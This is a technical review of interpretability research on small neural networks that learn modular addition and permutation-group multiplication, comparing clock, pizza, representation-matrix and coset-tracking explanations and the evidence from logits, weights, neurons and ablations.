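This factor breaks the task symmetry. Adding 1 to both a and c leaves a + b − c unchanged, so a fully symmetric network would produce the same logit, but a pizza circuit produces a different one. For p = 7 and frequency 1, the correct answer to 2 + 2 scores 2, while the correct answer to 0 + 4 scores only 0.445. Frequency 2 adds 1.802 to the score of the correct answer to 0 + 4, because 0 and 4 are close together on the second circle. Combining frequencies therefore has an extra benefit in pizza circuits.

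Zhong and colleagues based one test, distance irrelevance, on the a − b factor. It divides the typical spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same a − b by the spread among all pairs, so it is near 0 if the difference determines the logit. Another test, gradient symmetricity, measures whether small changes to the vectors for a and b have the same effect on a logit. They do in a pizza circuit, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, but in a clock circuit the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

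| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the midpoint account predicts.

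That network also had three weaker circles at twice the main frequencies. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together, so the weaker circles work best on the pairs that the main ones handle worst. With all six circles, accuracy was 100 per cent.

On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits. The clock formula, though wrong, still explained 75 per cent because the two formulas share a factor. Even for a perfect pizza circuit, the best-scaled clock formula would explain 8/π² of the variance, or about 81 per cent, so an explained variance of 80 per cent would not be strong evidence for a clock circuit. Nanda and colleagues' 95 per cent is too high for a pure pizza circuit but is consistent with a mixture of the two.

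Zhong and colleagues could shift networks between clocks and pizzas by blending constant and ordinary attention. Most networks looked like pizzas until ordinary attention reached a certain share of the blend, which was higher for wider networks, and after that most looked like clocks. However, these results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers and at most 12 per cent of the deeper ones. The test for circularity compares each main direction of the embedding with a single wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would also fail it. Some of the networks that failed had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional loops, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

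### One algorithm after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says that if n is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, then a number's remainders on division by them determine its value modulo n. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can add hours by adding their remainders on division by 3 and by 4. For 9 + 5, the remainders on division by 3 are 0 and 2, which add up to 2, and the remainders on division by 4 are 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The hours with remainder 2 on division by 3 form the coset {2, 5, 8, 11}, and those with remainder 2 on division by 4 form the coset {2, 6, 10}. The sum is 2, the only hour in both.

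A neuron can track such cosets with a cosine. On the 12-hour clock, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three hours, so it takes the same value throughout each coset {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. If n is prime, no frequency does this, because the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie next to one another on the circle for a given frequency. For p = 7, the circle for frequency 2 has the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The neighbours of 0 are 4 and 3, which gives the approximate coset {3, 0, 4}. For frequency 1 it is {6, 0, 1}. The two sets share only 0, just as the exact cosets shared only 2. The members of each set are the errors that score above zero for that frequency in the p = 7 table.

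McCracken and colleagues started with the stronger hypothesis that networks would learn the exact theorem whenever n has suitable factors. But the networks often learned one frequency with exact cosets and several without, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. They developed the approximate version because the stronger hypothesis failed.

It makes two testable claims. The first is that each first-layer neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. This claim held well for plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, and for both prime and composite n. In the plain networks, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

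The second claim is that the number of frequencies grows like the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues prove that this many randomly chosen, equally weighted frequencies are enough. By their bound, for n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores below 90 per cent of the correct answer's score. For n = 12,769, the square of 113, the same guarantee takes eight. The counts in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why an embedding or a second layer changes this.

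The evidence linking these networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is weaker than the evidence that their neurons compute waves. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that this result holds for every sinusoidal function, so it adds nothing to the finding that neurons compute waves. The number of frequencies isn't specific evidence for the Chinese Remainder Theorem either. The exact theorem cannot break a prime such as 113 into smaller moduli, yet Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies for that prime. Better evidence comes from addition modulo 66, where all the architectures favored frequencies with exact cosets.

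McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They next tried the dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon (S3 is the group for the triangle). In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report that the inputs to neurons again concentrate on exact and approximate cosets. But the matrix entries of these groups' two-dimensional irreps are waves, so a network that multiplied matrices could show the same concentration.

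### Why the phases matter

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) give more direct support for the claim that clocks and pizzas are alike. They trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59, and studied all neurons of the same frequency together. Each first-layer neuron has a wave in a and a wave in b, and each wave's phase determines where it peaks. In networks with constant or ordinary attention, the two phases were usually almost equal. The neurons' inputs then trace out a flat disc, as the pizza account predicts. The same was true of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock. Only networks with separate weights for a and b, like the standard network for S5, had unrelated phases.

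A short calculation shows what the phases do. Suppose each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU, which makes the algebra exact. Its input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). If φ and ψ vary independently and evenly across many neurons, the average contribution is

½cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's formula. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the average is

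cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the pizza's formula with a square in place of the absolute value. The same type of neuron can therefore produce either pattern of logits, and the clock's pattern does not require attention to multiply anything.

The results in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also fit this calculation. They trained a network with shared weights for the two inputs, which forces the phases to be equal. With p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, each neuron used a single frequency, the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, and each output phase was twice the input phase. They prove that such a network approximates a "flawed indicator function" of the correct answer. In the squared version, the frequencies add up to a peak at a + b and, when a and b differ, false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b.

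The other study, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026), used separate weights and trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules. Every network that grokked used the periodic method, and the study's checks ruled out the pizza algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice. Their evidence is strongest for the first layer. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention, but the two groups' distributions clearly differed, especially for gradient symmetricity. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also received a wave in a + b, so attention had already done part of the multiplication. A workshop paper by the same group as the first, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of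 Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, describes both types of transformer as containing pizza-like neurons early on and clock-like terms later. "One algorithm" fairly describes networks that add up waves at a few frequencies, but it is too coarse to predict whether a particular network's logits will depend on a − b, and therefore whether they respect the task symmetry.

### What a match in frequencies establishes

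Concentration on a few frequencies is evidence against a lookup table, and ablating those frequencies can confirm that the network uses them. The same concentration also appears outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in networks that read their inputs one at a time, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, in a simplified model of training, each neuron converges to a single frequency.

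A failure to find a few frequencies is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have used the wrong group. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) concerns multiplication modulo a prime, for which earlier work had reported that transformers use all frequencies. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime also form a cyclic group under multiplication, but in a different order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying the numbers adds their exponents. The relevant waves are therefore functions of the exponent. If we analyse one such wave, in its complex form, with the frequencies for addition, it contains every non-zero frequency in equal amounts, so a perfectly sparse network would look as if it had no structure.

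Even when the group is right, the frequencies leave much of the mechanism undetermined. They don't fix the phases, so they can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, and they don't show how many neurons contribute to the computation. Sager and colleagues changed only how training scaled each neuron's updates, and the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Both versions used the same periodic method, with test accuracies of 99.8 and 97.6 per cent, but networks that spread the computation more evenly were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. A language model may not even compute in the modulus of the question. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B adds hours and months in base 10 before converting the result.

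Modular addition is also a poor test of whether a network computes with matrices or cosets. In a cyclic group, a neuron with frequency k encodes part of a rotation matrix and also responds to an exact or approximate coset, so the same measurements support both accounts. The two accounts can differ more in their predictions for S5, which has larger irreps and many non-normal subgroups.

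## Permutations, first explanation: the network multiplies representation matrices

Chughtai and colleagues propose an algorithm that works for any finite group and argue that trained networks learn it. They claim first that the network encodes group elements with irreps, and second that it multiplies the resulting matrices. Most of their evidence tests only the first claim.

### The algorithm

They call the algorithm group composition via representations. For an irrep ρ, it has three steps:

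1. Convert the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character χ(abc⁻¹).

For example, with S3's triangle irrep and the inputs 213 and 132, the correct answer 231 scores 2, the three swaps score 0, and 123 and 312 score −1.

In the standard network, the embeddings would store the matrices for step 1 and the unembedding would store ρ(c⁻¹) for step 3. The trace in step 3 is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), so a linear layer can compute it. The ReLU neurons would therefore have to carry out step 2.

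The network needs a nonlinear step. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that no linear map can turn the encodings of several group elements into the encoding of their product. Similarly, in a linear network, the logit of c would be one number that depends on a and c plus another that depends on b and c. Averaged over all input pairs, the correct answer ab would then have the same logit as the wrong answer abh, for any fixed h other than the identity, so ab could not always have the highest logit.

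The algorithm's score peaks at c = ab. To prove this, let g = abc⁻¹ and let n be the size of the group. Multiplying n copies of any group element gives the identity, so ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is therefore a complex number whose nth power is 1, and so has absolute value 1. The character is the sum of d eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed d, and it equals d only if they are all 1. Because ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix, some change of coordinates makes ρ(g) diagonal, so if all its eigenvalues are 1, it must be the identity matrix. The character therefore equals d exactly when ρ(g) is the identity matrix, which is always the case when c = ab, because then g = e.

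Another candidate c ties with ab only if ρ maps abc⁻¹ to the identity matrix. A faithful irrep does this only for c = ab, so its peak is unique. Wu and colleagues note that every irrep of S5 with more than one dimension is faithful, so any one of them is enough. A network can also add the scores from several irreps, and the peak is then unique if e is the only element that all of them map to the identity matrix. On a 12-hour clock, frequency 3 cannot distinguish hours that are four apart, and frequency 4 cannot distinguish hours that are three apart, but together they identify the hour.

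Modular addition is a special case. If ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, the three steps become those of the clock procedure. The top-left entry of ρ(a)ρ(b) is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the character is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). Finding the right irreps in a network does not establish that it multiplies their matrices, as the pizza networks showed.

### Evidence from the logits

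Chughtai and colleagues compared the logits of one S5 network, over all input pairs and candidates, with the characters of the six non-trivial irreps. The logits had a correlation of 0.509 with the sign irrep's character, 0.767 with the standard irrep's, and zero with the other four.

The standard irrep of S5 is the counterpart of S3's triangle irrep. We get it from the 5-by-5 permutation matrices by removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal. Its character is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus 1.

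Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so adding the squares of the two correlations gives the share of the variance in the logits that the two characters explain together, which is 84.8 per cent. This description is sparse, since a fully symmetric network could still combine 120 independent patterns.

The sign irrep cannot solve the task alone, because it gives 60 candidates the same top score. It is still useful in combination with another irrep, as the scores in the table show. A candidate c's score depends only on the type of abc⁻¹, the permutation that turns c into the correct answer. The last column adds the two characters in roughly the trained network's proportions.

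| Type of abc⁻¹ | Number of candidates | Standard | Sign | Standard + ⅔ sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (correct answer) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.67 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1.33 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −1.67 |

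With the standard irrep alone, the correct answer leads by 2. The closest wrong answers are one swap away and have the opposite sign, so adding the sign irrep lowers their scores and raises the lead to 3. More weight on the sign irrep would not raise the lead further, because the wrong answers that are now closest have the same sign as the correct answer.

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether the network needs these two patterns. The intact network's test loss was 2.38 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 4.79 for giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the standard character from the logits raised the loss to 7.23, and removing the sign character raised it to 0.0006. Keeping only the two characters and removing the other 15 per cent of the variance cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the removed part was not helping.

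These results are good evidence that the network's outputs follow the two irreps, but little evidence that it multiplies representation matrices. Any method that produces the same scores would pass these tests, including one that tracks cosets.

### Evidence from the weights

The standard irrep's 4-by-4 matrix has 16 entries, and the sign irrep adds one more number. If the network stores only these two irreps, each embedding should contain 17 independent patterns out of a possible 120. Chughtai and colleagues combined each embedding with the layer after it, which gives the functions L and R, and found that both have rank 17. The standard irrep accounted for 93.0 per cent of each embedding and the sign irrep for 6.95 per cent, with essentially nothing left over. In random weights, the same 17 patterns would account for about 14 per cent.

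The two irreps accounted for slightly less of the output weights, with 84.5 per cent in the standard irrep, 9.58 per cent in the sign irrep and 5.96 per cent in neither. Removing that remainder lowered the loss by 12 per cent, while keeping only the remainder raised it to 4.80, the level of random guessing.

The sign irrep appeared in the logits after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard irrep after about 50,000, well before test error dropped at around 87,000. Each irrep appeared in the input and output weights at about the same time as in the logits.

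This is strong evidence that the network uses irreps, but it doesn't test whether the network multiplies their matrices, because the input weights process a and b separately, before the network combines them.

### Evidence from the neurons

Of the 128 hidden neurons, seven used only the sign irrep, 119 used only the standard irrep, and two never activated. Wu and colleagues later found the same specialisation in the S5 networks they trained, where each neuron's weights lay in a single irrep.

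Chughtai and colleagues then looked for the product in the hidden layer. Each entry of ρ(ab) takes one value for every input pair, so we can ask how much of a neuron's activity follows those entries and how much follows the entries of ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone. The shares of variance were:

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
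| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The product term is a small part of the standard neurons' activity, but the network depends on it. Removing it raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the sign product term raised the loss to only 0.0009. The network did not need the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b), and replacing the activations with the product terms alone lowered the loss to 7.00 × 10⁻⁷.

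This ablation shows that the output layer reads a code for the product and that the code lies in the two key irreps, but not how the network computed it. Any network that answers correctly must contain something that varies with ab, and removing it would ruin the answers however it was computed.

Chughtai and colleagues also reconstructed the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard irrep. This is not direct evidence of multiplication, because they first projected the activations onto the 16 patterns formed by the entries of ρ(ab). The projected activations are already combinations of those entries, so a change of coordinates can recover the matrices exactly as long as all 16 patterns are present. A complete lookup table with one neuron for each input pair would also pass this test. The reconstruction failed for irreps that the network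 had not learned, so it is another test of which irreps are present.

When rewritten in the coordinates of these matrices, the output weights closely matched the pattern needed to take the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This supports step 3 of the algorithm, but step 3 starts with ρ(ab) already computed, so the match doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices to get it.

### How could ReLU neurons multiply?

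For the sign irrep, we can follow the multiplication completely. Let s and t be the signs of a and b, each either 1 or −1. Two ReLU neurons can compute |s + t| and two more can compute |s − t|. These values are 2 and 0 if the signs agree and 0 and 2 if they differ, so half the first minus half the second is st. The seven sign neurons all had inputs of the form ±s ± t, and the output weights had the signs needed to combine the neurons' outputs into st.

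The variance shares confirm this account. For signs, ReLU(s + t) equals (1 + s + t + st)/2, so s, t and st must each explain one third of the variance, as they did in the trained network. This is evidence that the network multiplies, but only numbers that are 1 or −1. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the circuit is effectively an XOR gate, which tests whether two inputs differ, and would not multiply arbitrary numbers.

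The standard irrep is much harder. Each of the 16 entries of ρ(ab) is a sum of four products, so the whole matrix needs 64 products. Chughtai and colleagues give a four-neuron formula that multiplies x and y correctly if each is −1, 0 or 1, as most entries of their matrices are. Each neuron computes ReLU(±x ± y − 1) with a different pair of signs. The product xy is the sum of the two neurons whose signs match, minus the sum of the two whose signs differ. If x and y are both 1, for example, only the neuron with two plus signs is active, and it outputs 1.

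The main network cannot be using this formula. Each ReLU in the formula subtracts 1, but the network's hidden layer has no bias term, and its embeddings have almost no constant part that could replace it. The formula would also need four neurons for each of 64 products, or 256 in total, and only 119 are available. Chughtai and colleagues expect networks to multiply matrices more efficiently, but they do not identify the method. Wu and colleagues describe the ReLU computations in this account as "a black box".

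Matrix multiplication in a single hidden layer is possible if the neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Choose three vectors r, u and v for each neuron, and let

- L(a) = rᵀρ(a)u,
- R(b) = uᵀρ(b)v,
- the output weight for candidate c be rᵀρ(c)v.

L(a) and R(b) are single numbers, weighted sums of the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) respectively. The square of L(a) + R(b) contains the term 2L(a)R(b), in which ρ(a) and ρ(b) appear on either side of uuᵀ. If the vectors are independent and point in all directions equally often, uuᵀ averages to a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves the product ρ(a)ρ(b). The unwanted terms L(a)² and R(b)² cancel on average, and the total logit for c is proportional to χ(abc⁻¹).

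*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that training can produce such neurons. For any finite group, a simplified form of training drives each squaring neuron to a single irrep, up to complex conjugation, with weights that share vectors in the way just described. The proof assumes that the network trains on every input pair and that its logits start very small. It does not cover ReLU, so it makes matrix multiplication a plausible outcome of training but does not show that the S5 network multiplies matrices.

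The small product term in the standard neurons, 11.3 per cent, doesn't refute the algorithm either. An entry of ρ(ab) is a sum of four products, each of which shares only a quarter of its variation with the total, so much of what a multiplying neuron computes would have to cancel against other neurons. But Chughtai and colleagues derive no expected share for the standard neurons, although one can be derived for the sign neurons. They suspect that the unexplained 12.1 per cent is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer, but that explanation would fit many other values just as well. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the sign irrep, and argue that the evidence they could reproduce fits cosets equally well.

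### Seven groups and two kinds of universality

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups: C₁₁₃, C₁₁₈, S5, S6, A5 (the even permutations in S5), and the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. For each group they trained four networks of the standard design and four transformers, 56 models in all.

The use of irreps replicated well. On average, the key irreps held at least 93 per cent of the input and output weights for every group and architecture. Removing the product terms always raised the average loss above the level of guessing. These terms again made up only 8 to 17 per cent of the hidden activity on average.

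The match between logits and characters was much less consistent. For the cyclic groups, the characters of the key irreps explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variance in the logits. For the 40 networks trained on the other five groups, the figure ranged from 25 to 85 per cent, with a median of 53. The main network's 84.8 per cent is at the top of that range, so most of these networks follow the formula less closely than it does. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the rest of the variance to the ReLU layer, which produces other terms that the output weights cannot fully separate from the product.

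For the standard design, keeping only the product terms lowered the average loss on all five non-cyclic groups, as the algorithm predicts. On the cyclic group C₁₁₃, it raised the loss from 0.000016 to 0.0069. For the transformers on C₁₁₈, which is also cyclic, the loss rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.255. These increases show that the other terms in those networks were not just noise.

The purpose of the replication was to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, explaining one network goes a long way towards explaining others. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions:

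- **Strong universality** means that the same features and circuits appear in every network trained in a similar way.
- **Weak universality** means that the networks share underlying principles, but each one implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.

They conclude that their results support the weak version and contradict the strong one. All 56 networks used irreps, but which irreps they used varied even between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Four S5 networks of the standard design had two, two, three and four key irreps. Studying only the main network would have revealed just two of the six possible circuits. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead aim for a "periodic table" of features, a complete list from which each network learns some. The irreps of a finite group already form such a list.

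In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish weak and strong versions of universality. Under the weak version, networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even if they encode them differently. The strong version requires their internal encodings to converge too. Barez, Wu and colleagues judge the weak version to be better supported, since much of the evidence for the strong one comes from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

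The 56 networks support weak universality in the sense that they share irreps, which count as a recurring pattern. The stronger claim that they share an algorithm requires them all to use the multiplication step. McCracken and colleagues argue that the pizza and coset findings undermine this claim, because networks that solve the same task may use different algorithms.

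## Permutations, second explanation: the network tracks cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks with the same architecture on S5, and another 100 on S6, the 720 reorderings of six objects. They too found that each neuron's weights lie in a single irrep, but this did not tell them what the neurons compute. After many failed attempts to find out, they noticed a neuron that responded almost identically to all permutations in the same coset of a 20-element subgroup. They then found similar neurons throughout their networks.

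In this account, the network works out whether the product belongs to each of a set of cosets. One coset, for instance, contains all the permutations that send 1 to 5. The output layer then gives the highest score to the one permutation that fits all of these results.

### A neuron for odd and even

The simplest fact is whether the product is odd, which depends only on whether a and b are odd. Consider a neuron whose left input L is −1 for even permutations and 1 for odd ones, and whose right input R has the opposite signs. There are four cases:

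| a | b | L(a) + R(b) | After the ReLU | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Even | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Even | Odd | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The two inputs cancel whenever the product is even, so the neuron fires only when the product is odd. It can also output 0 for an odd product, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with all signs reversed would fire in that case.

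Chughtai and colleagues say that this kind of neuron multiplies two signs. The two explanations involve the same arithmetic for the sign irrep, so they can differ only for the larger irreps.

### A neuron for "1 goes to 5"

No other coset fact about S5 is this simple, because the other subgroups involved are not normal. For these subgroups, the network can use the cosets of two conjugate subgroups, one for each input.

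Let H1 be the subgroup of permutations that leave 1 in place, and H5 the subgroup of those that leave 5 in place. Each has 24 elements and five cosets. The product ab means "do b, then a", so two facts settle whether it sends 1 to 5:

- where b sends 1, which is b's left coset of H1;
- which object a sends to 5, which is a's right coset of H5.

The product sends 1 to 5 exactly when these are the same object. A neuron can compare them by subtraction, if its inputs have values such as these:

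| Object | L(a) if a sends this object to 5 | R(b) if b sends 1 to this object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose b sends 1 to 2, so R(b) = −2. If a sends 2 to 5, then L(a) = 2 and the sum L(a) + R(b) is 0. If a sends 1 to 5 instead, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. If a sends 4 to 5, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Any five different values would work, as long as each value of R is the negative of the matching value of L.

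When the two objects differ, knowing these two cosets rules out only the permutations that send 1 to 5. The product can be any of the other 96.

The table allows 25 combinations of L and R values, each covering 24 × 24 = 576 input pairs. The sum is zero in five combinations, positive in ten and negative in ten. The product therefore never sends 1 to 5 when the neuron fires, but silence doesn't establish that it does, because only a third of the silent cases are products that send 1 to 5.

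Trained networks compensate by using several neurons for the same fact. Stander and colleagues found one to 15 neurons per fact, typically about four. If four neurons each missed half the cases independently, all four would be inactive on about 6 per cent of the products that do not send 1 to 5. Two neurons with opposite signs would miss none, because one of them always fires when the sum is not zero.

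### From 25 facts to one permutation

There are 25 facts of the form "i goes to j", and each permutation in S5 makes five of them true. If the network has a reliable group of neurons for each fact, the groups for the five true facts stay silent and the other 20 fire. For the product 54321, the silent groups are those for "1 goes to 5", "2 goes to 4", "3 goes to 3", "4 goes to 2" and "5 goes to 1", and no other permutation leaves the same five silent.

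The output layer can use these facts without decoding them one by one. When the neurons for "1 goes to 5" fire, their output weights lower the logits of the 24 candidates that send 1 to 5 and raise the other 96. In a simplified version, each group that fires subtracts 1 from the candidates it rules out, so a candidate loses one point for each object it sends to a different place than ab does. The correct answer loses nothing, while the closest wrong answers lose 2 because they are one swap away.

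The output weights of the trained networks fit this description. Their average correlation was 0.81 between neurons that track the same coset and close to zero between neurons that track different cosets of conjugate subgroups.

A network can use other subgroups in the same way. The 20-element subgroup that Stander and colleagues noticed first has six conjugates, counting itself, which gives 36 facts, each true of 20 permutations. Every network had a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons for subgroups like H1. Many also used other subgroups, sometimes with only one or two neurons for each.

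### Measuring coset concentration

To check this beyond a few examples, Stander and colleagues needed a number for how closely a neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup. For a function f on the group and a subgroup H, they define coset concentration as

C_H(f) = (sum over the cosets of H of the variance of f within the coset) ÷ (variance of f over the whole group).

A score of 0 means f is constant on every coset, so lower scores mean a closer match. A random function on S5 scores close to the number of cosets, so about 5 for H1.

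The six arbitrary numbers assigned earlier to the elements of S3 (9, 1, 7, 1, 2 and 4) score 1.98 for the subgroup {123, 213}, but only 0.375 for {123, 132}. A researcher who tries several subgroups of a small group and keeps the best score can therefore find apparent structure by chance. This is much less likely in S5, where the function has 120 values.

Stander and colleagues could try all 156 subgroups of S5 on each neuron and keep the lowest score. (The subgroup that contains only the identity has to be left out, because every function scores 0 on it.) Across the S5 and S6 networks, more than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1, and most scored below 0.000001, which means they are practically constant on each coset. A score just below 1 is weak evidence of coset tracking, since with two cosets almost half of the variance could still lie within them.

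This is the best evidence for cosets because irreps alone don't predict it. A function in the standard irrep has 16 free numbers, but only four remain if it must also be constant on the right cosets of H5. Most functions in the irrep would therefore fail this test, and the matrix-multiplication algorithm gives no reason to expect trained neurons to pass it.

### Ablations and interventions

Stander and colleagues also tested the networks with groups of neurons removed. When they kept only neurons with more than 90 per cent concentration on a single irrep, average accuracy was 98.2 per cent over 107 S5 networks and 100 per cent over 24 S6 networks. When they removed those neurons and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 8 per cent for S5 and 4 per cent for S6, so the networks' accuracy depends almost entirely on the selected neurons. However, they selected neurons by irrep rather than by coset,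 so the matrix-multiplication account predicts the same result.

Stander and colleagues made more specific interventions, altering the S5 networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the neurons compare cosets by cancellation. The table gives averages over 128 networks. N(m, s) is normally distributed noise with mean m and spread s.

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
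| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise from N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add noise from N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
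| Add noise from N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise from N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 |

Swapping the left and right embeddings tested whether they hold different information. In the coset explanation, the left embedding stores right cosets and the right embedding stores left cosets, so neither can replace the other. After the swap, the networks did no better than guessing.

The sign changes tested the cancellation. If both inputs change sign, sums that were zero stay at zero. The other sums change sign, so neurons fire where the ReLU used to block them, and vice versa. The loss did not change, which suggests that only a sum's distance from zero matters. Changing only one input's sign turns the subtraction into an addition, so inputs that should cancel usually reinforce each other. The neurons that fire then count against the correct answer, which would explain why accuracy fell below chance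 and the loss rose far above its chance level.

Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value tested whether the ReLU was discarding useful information. With the absolute value, a neuron outputs zero only when its inputs cancel, so it no longer misses half of the cases it should rule out. The loss fell by a factor of about five million, even though the networks had been trained with a ReLU.

Adding noise tested whether zero is the important threshold. If the exact size of a positive activation carries no information, moderate noise should do little harm, and that was the result. Noise that pushes activations up should do more harm than noise that pushes them down, because it makes neurons fire against true facts. Noise with mean 1 caused errors on 12 per cent of inputs, and noise with mean −1 caused errors on 2 per cent.

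All these results agree with the coset account. But Wu and colleagues later found that the same changes had effects in the same directions in networks trained on addition modulo 53, a group with no subgroups that a coset circuit could use.

### The case against matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues' first piece of evidence was that the logits correlate with the characters of the key irreps. Stander and colleagues reply that a network that counts cosets would also show this correlation. In the simplified version of the output layer, a candidate's logit is the number of objects it sends to the same place as ab does, minus 5. This differs from the standard character only by a constant, so the correlation is perfect. Stander and colleagues extend the argument to other subgroups, where the match with the character can be looser.

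Similar algebra accounts for most of the other evidence. The 25 facts about a permutation are the entries of its 5-by-5 permutation matrix. The standard irrep is derived from this matrix, and its 16 entries contain the same information as the 25 facts.

| Chughtai and colleagues' finding | Why coset tracking could also produce it |
|---|---|
| Each embedding contains 17 independent patterns, in the standard and sign irreps | Facts of the form "i goes to j" supply 16 patterns once their averages are removed, and the sign supplies one |
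| The matrices ρ(ab) can be recovered from the hidden layer | They are weighted sums of the 25 facts about ab |
| Removing the ρ(ab) terms ruins the network's answers | This removes the facts about ab |

Stander and colleagues could not replicate the multiplication step. Except for the sign irrep, they found neither stored representation matrices nor a mechanism that multiplied them. They think the main problem with the earlier account is that it never specified how a single ReLU layer would multiply two matrices, which made the account hard to test.

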